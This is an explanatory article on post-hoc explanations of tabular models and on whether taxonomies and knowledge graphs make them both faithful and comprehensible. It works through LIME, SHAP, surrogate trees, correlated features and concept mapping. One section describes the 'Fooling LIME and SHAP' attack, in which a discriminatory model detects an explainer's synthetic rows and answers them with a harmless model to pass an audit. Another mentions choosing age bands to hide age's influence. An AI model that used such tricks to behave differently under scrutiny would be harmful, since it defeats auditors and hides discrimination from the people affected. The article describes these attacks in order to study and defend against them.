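# Adding Taxonomies and Knowledge Graphs to Explanations of Tabular Models: Faithfulness and Comprehensibility

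## What tabular explanations, taxonomies and knowledge graphs are

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a table, where each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column records one fact about it, such as income or blood pressure. Many such models combine hundreds of decision trees or the layers of a neural network, so nobody can follow their calculations by eye. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Common methods use only the model and the data, so they express their explanations in the table's own columns and codes. Researchers have tried to improve these explanations by adding stored domain knowledge, such as a hierarchy of medical terms or a network of facts about lending. This may make the explanations easier to understand, but they may not still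 describe the model accurately.

A made-up loan model, small enough to check by hand, has three yes/no columns: good income, good savings and no missed payments. It scores 1 (approval) if all three hold and 0 otherwise. An explanation of an approval needs something to compare the applicant with. Here, that is an applicant who has none of the three and so scores 0.

### LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees

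LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deals with one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the case in question and make many altered copies of it, with some of its features switched off. They run the model on every copy, give more weight to copies close to the original, and fit a linear model with few terms to the scores. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

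$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $L$ is the weighted error of $g$ as an imitation of $f$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for instance by its number of non-zero coefficients.

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can test them all. If a copy's weight halves with each column in which it differs from the approved applicant, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 4/9 for every column and a constant of −16/27. The equal coefficients are right, since the three columns have the same role in the model. But the fit gives the approved applicant a score of about 0.74, while the model gives 1, because a straight line can't match an all-or-nothing rule. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear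 explanation. They suggested measuring the explanation's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives each column an attribution, a number for how much that column contributed to the prediction. Its attributions must add up exactly. They come from the Shapley value, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the columns as the players. If $N$ is the set of all columns and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the columns in $S$ are known, the attribution of column $i$ is

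$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula considers every order in which the columns can be switched on one by one. The attribution of column $i$ is the average change in the score when $i$ is switched on, taken over all these orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$.

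The procedure does not define what it means for a column to be unknown. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several definitions. The simplest is Baseline Shapley, in which an unknown column takes its value from the comparison case. For the loan model, $v(S)$ is then 1 only when $S$ contains all three columns. A column therefore changes the score only when it is added last, which happens in two of the six orders, so each column gets 1/3. These shares add up to 1, the whole difference between the two applicants' scores. A column that the model never uses would get 0.

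Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP differently, by averaging the model's output over cases that share the known values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this conditional version as the standard one and estimates the averages with tabular foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tables. The conditional version can give credit to columns that the model ignores.

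LIME and SHAP both produce a constant plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The constant and the feature numbers must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same.

A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, trained to imitate a complicated one by predicting its outputs on a set of cases. In *Concept Tree* (2019), the original model still makes the decisions, and the tree explains them. Such trees, of which Trepan (1996) is an early example, are what *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) classes as global explanations, because they cover the model's behaviour as a whole, while LIME and SHAP cover a single prediction. A tree with three tests in a row reproduces the loan model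 perfectly, but real models are rarely that easy to reproduce. Beckh, Müller and colleagues point out in *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning* that the larger the surrogate has to be to imitate the model, the less it explains.

### Taxonomies, knowledge graphs and ontologies

A concept is a named category in a store of domain knowledge, such as "payment record" or "heart disease". A taxonomy arranges concepts in a hierarchy, in which each is a kind of, or belongs under, a broader one. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of a tourist board whose hierarchy puts food festivals under festivals and festivals under events, so that a computer can count any food festival as an event. The smaller taxonomy for the loan model puts income and savings under "finances" and missed payments under "payment record". This is enough to group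 the columns, but a taxonomy can't record that an applicant works for a particular employer, because its only relation is between narrower and broader concepts.

A knowledge graph removes that limit. It is a network of entities and concepts joined by named relations of any kind. For example, "Santiago is the capital of Chile" becomes two nodes with a link labelled "capital" between them. A plain link cannot express a general statement, such as Hogan and colleagues' example "all capitals are cities". A graph needs rules or an ontology to represent that statement and to conclude from it that Santiago is a city.

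An ontology is a formal description of concepts and their relations from which a computer can draw inferences. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe it as a core taxonomy with axioms around it. In their university example, every professor is a researcher with a tenured position, and every researcher is a person with a PhD. Given that Mike is a professor, a program can infer that he has a PhD. Other axioms specify how relations behave, for example that "collaborates with" holds in both directions and "supervised by" in only one.

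The boundaries are looser in practice, since many knowledge graphs are organised by an ontology, and Hogan and colleagues concede that the definition of a knowledge graph is still contentious. They also point out that an ontology records a convention. If it defines an event as having exactly one venue, the Olympics are not an event, but another ontology may define events to include them. They add that most graphs are incomplete, so a missing link between two concepts is not evidence that they are unrelated. An explanation that relies on such a source inherits its conventions and gaps.

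### Faithfulness, fidelity, comprehensibility and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually does. For surrogates, one measure of faithfulness is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. Fidelity is a rough measure, because a surrogate tree that refuses everyone agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight possible applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%, but contains no information about how the model works. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use an explanation, as measured by their performance or ratings. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe or a knowledge source states, whether or not the model works that way.

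An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the bank's table labels the no-missed-payments column NMP, and the explanation reads "Refused because NMP = 0". The applicant has good income and good savings, so the model would have approved the application if NMP had been 1, and the explanation is faithful. Read as a general rule (approve exactly when NMP = 1), it has poor fidelity because it agrees with the model on only five of the eight possible applicants. The applicant doesn't know what NMP means, so they can't use the explanation. It is also implausible when judged against a lending handbook that bases decisions on income alone.

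A different model might score by postcode, in a region where the refused postcodes happen to be the ones where people miss payments. The rule would match nearly every decision although the model never uses NMP, so the sentence would have fidelity but none of the other properties. If postcodes and missed payments were unrelated, it would lose fidelity too. In that case, the sentence would have only comprehensibility when shown to a bank analyst who knows codes such as NMP, and only plausibility when shown to the puzzled applicant alongside a handbook that lists missed payments as grounds for refusal.

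Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their argument for keeping these properties apart also applies to tabular models. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending.

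Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no. That degree is still hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

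### Where the knowledge can enter

Beckh and colleagues classify uses of prior knowledge in explainable machine learning by where the knowledge is added. Developers can add it to the model's training or to the explanation method, or they can extract new knowledge from explanations and use it to retrain the model. Only adding it to the explanation method leaves the trained model unchanged. Confalonieri and Guizzardi instead classify uses of ontologies by purpose. Ontologies can provide a shared vocabulary for designing explanation systems, support common-sense reasoning by linking features to concepts, or make an explanation more general or more specific to suit its reader. In a newer review, *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues cover 31 articles and find that ontologies tend to enrich the meaning of explanations,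 but that evidence from users remains limited.

A post-hoc method for tables can use knowledge at four points. All four depend on a mapping, the set of links from the table's columns and values to concepts.

One is the choice of cases to test, such as LIME's altered copies or the candidates in a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient at risk of diabetes. A search without knowledge might recommend lowering blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. A search that favours the features this patient knows about might recommend running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg.

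Knowledge can also shape the surrogate, so that a tree tests general concepts instead of raw columns. Confalonieri and Guizzardi reproduce two trees for a loan decision, one built with an ontology and one without, that test different features. With attributions, the knowledge can determine how features are grouped. For example, income and savings may get a single number for "finances", whose size depends on how the calculation uses the grouping.

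Finally, a taxonomy or knowledge graph can be used to translate a finished explanation for its reader. In a heart-attack example from Confalonieri and Guizzardi, the doctor's version mentions asymptomatic chest pain, an upsloping peak segment and a probability of 89%, while the patient's version, which they derive through the ontology, mentions high blood pressure and a high risk. Language models now do some of this translation. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) presents a system for manufacturing that retrieves relevant facts from a knowledge graph and uses a language model to put a prediction into plain words.

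Jeyasothy and colleagues offer a general formula that makes the cost of adding knowledge visible. The method looks for the explanation $e$ with the lowest combined value of two terms, for instance

$$\text{penalty}(e) + \lambda \cdot \text{incompatibility}(e, E)$$

For a surrogate, the penalty is its error in imitating the model. $E$ is the set of features the reader knows about, and incompatibility can be the number of surrogate features outside $E$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much familiarity matters. If the aim is to teach the reader something new, the definition can instead penalise features the reader already knows.

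Suppose a reader of the loan model knows only about income and savings, and error is the share of the eight possible applicants on which the tree and the model disagree. The exact tree has no error but uses one unfamiliar column, so its total penalty is $\lambda$. A tree that tests only income and savings is wrong on one of the eight applicants, so its total penalty is 1/8. Any $\lambda$ above 1/8 therefore selects a tree that never mentions missed payments, even though the model refuses everyone who has missed one. Beckh and colleagues warn of this danger in general terms. They write that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that adding a comprehensible source of knowledge "should not lead to a false sense of security".

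## How explanations computed from data alone go wrong

Domain knowledge improves an explanation only if it fixes the fault that the explanation has. An explanation that misdescribes the model needs a different calculation, because plainer wording would only make the error more convincing. Plainer wording is the right fix when the explanation is correct but uses obscure codes, which a different calculation would not make easier to read.

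### Impossible rows

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered rows, many of which don't describe a realistic person. If a table has a separate yes/no column for each occupation, LIME can produce a person with two occupations or none, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The usual SHAP software fills in columns it treats as unknown with values from other people's rows, which can produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate. The explanation depends on the model's scores for such rows, even though no training example constrained those scores.

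Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often randomly generated rows are physically impossible. Burger picked 250 people from Adult, a 1994 US census extract often used as test data, and generated 5,000 rows around each by adding random noise to five numerical columns. About 73% of the rows broke a physical limit, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative or that a week has 168 hours. Making the noise follow the correlations between columns did not help (73.20% of rows, against 72.86% with independent noise). Capital gains and capital losses are mostly zero in this table, and when both are zero, noise that is equally likely to go up or down makes at least one of them negative about three times in four. A table without such columns would have a far lower rate. Burger also tried drawing whole records from the 150 most similar people, which cannot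 break these limits unless the real data already do.

In 2019, researchers had already shown how a dishonest developer could exploit such rows. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants a discriminatory model to pass an audit. They built a model $f$ that decides by race or gender alone and a harmless model $\psi$ that decides by something irrelevant, such as a made-up random column. They then trained a random forest to tell real rows from altered ones, and used it as a switch:

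$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real row} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The combined model makes discriminatory decisions about real people but uses the harmless model for most of the explainer's queries. The attack succeeds when the race or gender column is no longer ranked first in the explanation. Slack and colleagues also checked how often the combined model still made the same decision as $f$ on held-out real rows.

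| Data | Real basis of decisions | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions as $f$ (LIME attack / SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

SHAP resisted the attack somewhat better. When the harmless model used two irrelevant columns instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The attacker also lost up to a quarter of the intended decisions when hiding race from SHAP's ranking. When the switch could not distinguish real rows from altered ones, the attack failed and both methods correctly ranked race first.

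A model that wasn't built to deceive has no such switch, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. But the experiment shows that an explanation can depend almost entirely on how the model behaves on rows that no real applicant would have. Ontology-guided sampling is meant to keep the altered rows realistic.

### Columns that move together

When columns are correlated, Shapley attributions depend on how the method fills in the columns it treats as unknown. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. A model returns column 1 and ignores column 2, but in the data the two columns are always equal. Both are 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest. The case to explain, (1, 1), scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the two attributions must add up to the difference, 0.5.

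Independent filling-in draws a value for an unknown column from that column's usual values, regardless of the values in the known columns. Conditional filling-in draws only from rows that share the known values.

| Known columns | Score, independent | Score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Column 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Column 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when column 2 alone is known. Independent filling-in then takes column 1 to be 0 half the time. Conditional filling-in looks at rows where column 2 is 1, and in all of them column 1 is 1 as well. Averaging over the two orders in which the columns can become known gives, for independent filling-in,

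$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0$$

and for conditional filling-in,

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25$$

The independent version measures how the score changes when someone sets one input by hand and leaves the others alone. Changing column 2 doesn't affect the score, so it gets 0. The conditional version measures how much knowing an input's value tells us about the score. Knowing either column is enough to work out the score exactly, so they share the credit. A lender that has to show which inputs its model uses needs the independent version. Someone who suspects that decisions follow ethnicity through another column may want the conditional one.

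Janzing and colleagues argue that only the independent version describes the model, since an explanation should not credit a column that the model does not use. They are right about faithfulness, but in the example the independent version relies on the row (0, 1), which never occurs, so it brings back the problem of impossible rows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, and notes that the conditional version requires a further model of how the columns are related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead credits a column with its total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other columns. This requires causal knowledge, which a knowledge graph can record but a taxonomy does not.

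Grouping the two columns removes the conflict in this small case. Under either version, knowing both columns instead of neither raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the pair gets 0.5. The conflict returns if a third column is correlated with the pair. Still, groups have theoretical support. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single columns fail even for very simple functions with one set of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

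### Methods and models that disagree

For the approved applicant in the loan model, LIME gave every column 4/9 and Baseline Shapley gave every column 1/3. Both are correct by their own definitions, and practitioners seem to know this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. They still wanted the methods to agree on which columns matter most, in what order and in which direction, but 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

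Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, on COMPAS and German Credit. For a neural network trained on seven COMPAS columns, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning one method tended to rank columns high where the other ranked them low. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 columns. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

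In a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including what it means for a column to be absent, which case is used for comparison, and which altered rows count as nearby. On this view, the methods answer different questions, so it is usually a mistake to ask which one is correct. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, likewise expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful. The disagreement is still a problem, because a person refused a loan will normally see only one explanation and won't be told which question it answers.

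Random sampling adds a smaller amount of disagreement. Patel ran each method repeatedly on the same 120 people from Adult. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the three most important columns typically stayed the same. Krishna and colleagues used large samples, so this noise is unlikely to explain the negative correlations they found.

Retraining the model can also change the explanation. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two correlated columns affect the outcome in exactly the same way. Five neural networks all predicted the outcome well, but their SHAP attributions differed, and the average across the five was 4.65 for one column and 3.90 for the other. Each explanation may be faithful to its own network, but it is a mistake to read the ranking as a fact about the world. Laberge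 and colleagues therefore report only the rankings on which all good models agree, and suggest that practitioners use background knowledge to decide which of two unranked columns matters more in reality. That makes sense for studying the world, but not for explaining a particular network, which may well rely more on the column that the expert considers unimportant.

### What an attribution cannot establish

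A positive attribution does not necessarily mean that raising the column would raise the score, and a zero does not necessarily mean that the column makes no difference, though people often read them this way. For example, suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an applicant has an income of 5. One model scores income/10, a second gives everyone 0.5, and a third scores 1 − income/10. All three give this applicant 0.5, which is also their average score over the population. SHAP's attribution for income is the applicant's score minus that average, so it is 0 for all three models, even though more income would raise the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the third.

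Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, each column gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Now suppose someone uses only a column's attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as a rising score and a falling one. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour, whatever the rest of the model looks like, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

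$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's scores far from the case, where a flexible model can take almost any shape. The theorem assumes such flexibility, which neural networks have and linear models lack. It also assumes that the column can vary continuously around the case and that the comparison data include values further away. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the loan model's yes/no columns, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to columns with more than a few distinct values.

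To see whether this theoretical failure matters in practice, they also trained neural networks on five standard tables, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether they could use attributions to infer if raising a column's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the column at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because both questions concern a small neighbourhood around the input, but they also failed in many cases.

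Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the column and run the model again. In one calculation for ten columns, about 20,000 runs would find a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the score cannot change too steeply. Their theorem limits what a reader may conclude from a SHAP value, but it doesn't make the value wrong as a share of the distance between the score and the average. The same limit applies when columns are grouped, because they extend the theorem to groups.

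### Correct explanations that people cannot read

An explanation can pass all the tests described so far and still be useless to its reader. The code NMP for "no missed payments" was a mild example. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the columns of a table often have little connection in meaning, unlike the pixels in a picture or the words in a sentence. A reader cannot tell from the data alone that two columns belong together.

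Data preparation makes this worse. Many models accept only numbers, so developers use one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with one yes/no column per category. In Patel's version of Adult, this turned 12 columns into 106, and an explainer working on the encoded table would give occupation 15 separate attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe a medical explanation in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that attributes a low cancer risk both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false. They add the attributions of the encoded columns to get one number for the original column.

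Engineered features, which developers calculate from other columns, are harder to convert back into the original columns. A model might use the logarithm of debt divided by income, rescaled so that the average applicant has a value of 0. Even if the attribution to that quantity is exact, the applicant may not be able to learn from it whether to pay off debt or earn more.

Explanations can also be too long to take in. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that nobody can take in a 500-column row at a glance, because working memory holds only about seven items. They recommend presenting small sets of related columns as single concepts, based on psychology and earlier studies rather than a new experiment. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked only at the top 5 to 10 columns. If a model's reliance on finances is spread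 over 20 columns with small attributions, such a short list may leave finances out entirely.

A small surrogate tree avoids long lists but can make the model look simpler than it is. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with clean reports from two credit agencies, and the agencies have agreed about every past applicant. A tree that tests only agency A's report matches every past decision, so its fidelity is 100% and adding agency B would not improve it. If agency B then wrongly reports a problem for an applicant whose report from agency A is clean, the model refuses the loan, but the tree predicts approval and doesn't show that agency B matters. A tree that tests a concept covering both reports could at least direct the applicant to the credit reports.

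Merging values into broader categories can make a column seem less important, which is a risk for any use of a taxonomy. Hwang and colleagues sorted age into 12 bands while keeping the model fixed, and for one person age fell from the most important column to the fifth. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. The researchers also designed an attack that searches for age bands that hide age's role.

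Patel's later experiment found a smaller effect. Sorting age into 3, 5 or 10 bands changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than random noise in all six versions tested, but the ranking of columns barely changed and the top three typically stayed the same. Unlike Hwang and colleagues, Patel did not search for bands that would hide age, and kept each category column whole for the explainers. Patel also proves that, for SHAP, sorting ages into bands before passing them to a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the model for people of different ages. With three equal-width bands, for example, everyone under 41 is treated as 29. Part of the change in attribution is therefore correct for people of the substituted ages. Unlike merging values before the calculation, adding up finished attributions leaves the model's inputs unchanged.

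### Which faults domain knowledge can repair

Adding domain knowledge to an explanation cannot repair the model. The lending model that scores by postcode has learned a spurious pattern, so a faithful explanation has to include the postcode. Burger notes that a surrogate that imitates a model well also copies its errors and spurious relationships. A knowledge graph can help a reviewer notice the problem, for instance by showing that postcode is not an accepted ground for refusal. But a method that uses the same graph to favour familiar reasons might hide the problem by reporting missed payments, which happen to match the refused postcodes.

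| Fault | Could a taxonomy or knowledge graph help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible altered rows | Partly | Stored rules can exclude negative capital gains or two occupations where only one is allowed. They do not exclude combinations that are possible but very rare. |
| A model built to deceive the explainer | Partly | More realistic rows are harder for the model to detect, but an attacker can train a better detector. |
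| Credit that depends on how correlated columns are filled in | Partly | Knowledge can suggest which columns to group, and a graph of causes supports causal attributions. Someone must still choose the question. |
| Methods that disagree | Rarely | Grouping can hide swaps between related columns, but the methods still measure different things. |
| Equally good models with different explanations | Not for explaining one model | Knowledge can suggest which column matters in the world, but not which one this model uses. |
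| Attributions that do not reveal what a change would do | No | The theorem also covers groups. The remedy is to change the input and run the model again. |
| Codes | Yes | A correct mapping replaces the code with a name that readers know. |
| One-hot columns | Yes | The mapping can reunite the parts of one original column, though a good data dictionary can do this too. |
| Engineered features | Partly | A graph can link the feature to its ingredients if someone has recorded how it was calculated. |
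| Long lists | Yes, at a risk | Broader concepts shorten the list, but they can also hide a column such as race. |
| A small tree that omits correlated columns | Partly | A test on a shared concept can bring the omitted column back into view, but may not show how the model combines the columns. |
| A spurious pattern in the model | No | Knowledge can flag the pattern, but removing it means changing the model or its data. |

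## Linking the columns of a table to concepts

Every repair that uses a taxonomy or knowledge graph starts from a mapping of columns to concepts. Mistakes in this mapping are easy to miss later, because an explanation with the wrong concept name reads as smoothly as one with the right name.

### Building the mapping

Suppose the loan table now has ten columns. The developer first chooses a knowledge source whose concepts the readers already use, such as clinical terms for doctors or a few lending terms for applicants. The developer then finds out what each column name means, which often requires asking whoever collected the data, and links it to a concept. SemTab is a yearly contest in matching tables to knowledge graphs, and its organisers warn in *About the Challenge* that names are often missing, incomplete or ambiguous.

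Coded values in a column need their own links to concepts. *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses pandemic data in which levels 1 to 4 run from low to high incidence, but 0 stands for a missing or undefined value. Anyone who reads 0 as the lowest level will mistake a week with missing data for one with almost no infections.

The developer must also decide how general each concept should be. *Results of SemTab 2024* (Hassanzadeh, Abdelmageed and colleagues) describes a scoring rule for column types that gives full marks for the most specific correct type. A type that is $d$ steps too broad scores $0.8^d$, for up to five steps, and one that is $d$ steps too narrow scores $0.7^d$, for up to three. In the tourist board's hierarchy, "event" is two steps above "food festival", so labelling a column of food festivals as "event" would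 score 0.64. Labelling a column of assorted events as "food festival" would score 0.49 and would also be false for many rows. For explanations, the safest choice is to link each column to the most specific correct concept and let the taxonomy supply broader ones for readers who want them.

A column's units and direction also matter when linking it to a concept. One of Cappuccio and colleagues' columns holds the logarithm of a ship's distance from the nearest port. If that column is linked to a concept such as "closeness to port", a high value means less of the concept. The sign of an attribution shows whether the column pushed the score up or down, not whether the column's value was high.

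Finally, an expert checks every link, including the decision to leave a column without one. Part of the finished mapping might look like this:

| Column | Values | Concept | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMP | 1 = no missed payments, 0 = at least one | Payment record | 1 is better |
| INC_M | Monthly income, thousands of euros | Finances | Higher means more |
| EMP | 1 = unemployed, 2 = temporary job, 3 = permanent job, 0 = not stated | Employment | 1 to 3 runs from less to more secure; 0 is off the scale |
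| RISK_IX | Undocumented | None | Unknown |

### Choosing a knowledge source

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard medical or biological ontology, such as SNOMED CT or the Gene Ontology | Specialists maintain it, and links to common codes may already exist | It is large, and its terms may puzzle patients |
| General knowledge graph, such as Wikidata or DBpedia | It covers almost any subject | Its detail is uneven, and it may lack a bank's or hospital's own terms |
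| Small hand-built taxonomy | It fits the table and its readers | It takes expert time and reflects its makers' views |
| Taxonomy or ontology drafted by a language model | It takes minutes | Someone still has to check it |

Existing links can save a lot of work. ReEx, a method for generalising finished explanations, uses existing links from genes to Gene Ontology terms. A bank is unlikely to find anything similar for its columns, so it will often have to either build a small taxonomy by hand or correct a machine-generated draft.

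Llugiqi, Ekaputra and Sabou (2025) tested ontologies drafted by language models in *From Experts to LLMs*. They gave three models the full names of the 14 columns in a heart-disease table and asked each for an ontology with exactly 29 classes, six relations and at most five levels. These limits came from a hand-built ontology for the same table. A program checked each draft against the limits and requested a new one if the draft failed.

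| | Hand-built | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average subclasses per parent class | 2.42 | 4.00 | 3.11 | 2.00 |
| Similarity to the hand-built network (1 = same) | – | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of a nearest-neighbour model | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The drafts shared few class names with the hand-built ontology, though this measure ignores synonyms. For the last row, the researchers turned each ontology into extra columns and trained models to predict heart disease for 303 patients. Llama's draft matched the hand-built ontology, while the other two were about ten points behind. This gap was almost the same under all four ways of turning the ontologies into numbers, so something other than the quality of the concepts may have caused it. The differences with neural networks were much smaller than the variation between test runs.

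This is weak evidence for using such drafts in explanations. Llugiqi and colleagues measured structure, similarity and prediction, which don't show whether a cardiologist would accept the links. An ontology can improve predictions even if half its labels are wrong. The experiments also date from February 2025, and newer models may do better. *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview* reports that in a separate contest on building ontologies with language models, systems that combined commercial language models with components tuned to the subject did best.

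### How often automatic links are wrong

Error rates for the linking step itself are easier to find. In one part of the 2024 SemTab contest, systems saw only the names of tables and columns and had to match them to terms from a fixed list. In 2025, systems linked individual cells of Wikipedia tables to Wikidata entries, or marked them as having no match. *Results of SemTab 2025* (Hassanzadeh, Cremaschi and colleagues) gives the scores for the 2025 task.

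| Task | Best system | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 141 columns to 2,881 DBpedia terms, first choice correct | 75% | 55% |
| Same task, correct term among first five | 92% | 70% |
| 1,192 columns to 1,192 glossary terms, first choice correct | 83% | 49% |
| Same task, correct term among first five | 98% | 68% |
| 84,907 cells to Wikidata entries, correct | 76% | 60% |

Even the best system linked one column in four to the wrong DBpedia term. The glossary task was probably easier, because the organisers had derived the glossary partly from the same column names. If errors were independent, a system that links 75% of columns correctly would get all ten columns of the loan table right in about 6% of attempts, and one that links 83% correctly would do so in about 16%. Judging by the scores for the first five choices, it would be better for the program to propose five concepts and for a person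 to pick one or reject them all.

Systems that could also read the cells did better on some tables. In 2024 the best one scored 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 for column types on two sets of general tables, with partial credit for types that were too broad or too narrow. A system based on a language model scored 0.72 and 0.19 on the same sets. On biodiversity and biomedical tables, the best scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.87. The organisers had generated all these tables from knowledge graphs, and much of the content was names of things. A credit table consists largely of numbers and codes, which give a program less information, so the error rate may well be higher. SemTab now evaluates new systems on a rolling basis, so these figures will become outdated.

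One part of the 2025 contest let systems answer "I do not know" when their confidence was low. A mapping tool for explanations should also have this option, because a checker can see that a link is missing but may not notice a wrong link given with confidence.

### Mappings as logic, and a record of the model

A table of links is enough for renaming columns. Ontology-based data management goes further and writes the links as logic, so that a computer can draw conclusions from them. Papi (2025) describes its three layers in *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*: the data, the ontology and the mapping between them. Each entry in the mapping is a pair

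$$\langle \varphi(x), \psi(x) \rangle$$

where $\varphi$ is a condition on the columns of case $x$ and $\psi$ is a statement about $x$ in the ontology's terms. In Papi's example, $\varphi$ is that two columns add up to 3 or less, and $\psi$ is that $x$ is a student. If the mapping is "sound", every case that meets the condition is a student, but there may be other students. If it is "exact", there are no others. For a bank that links NMP = 1 to "reliable payer", only the exact version allows a program to conclude that an applicant with NMP = 0 is unreliable.

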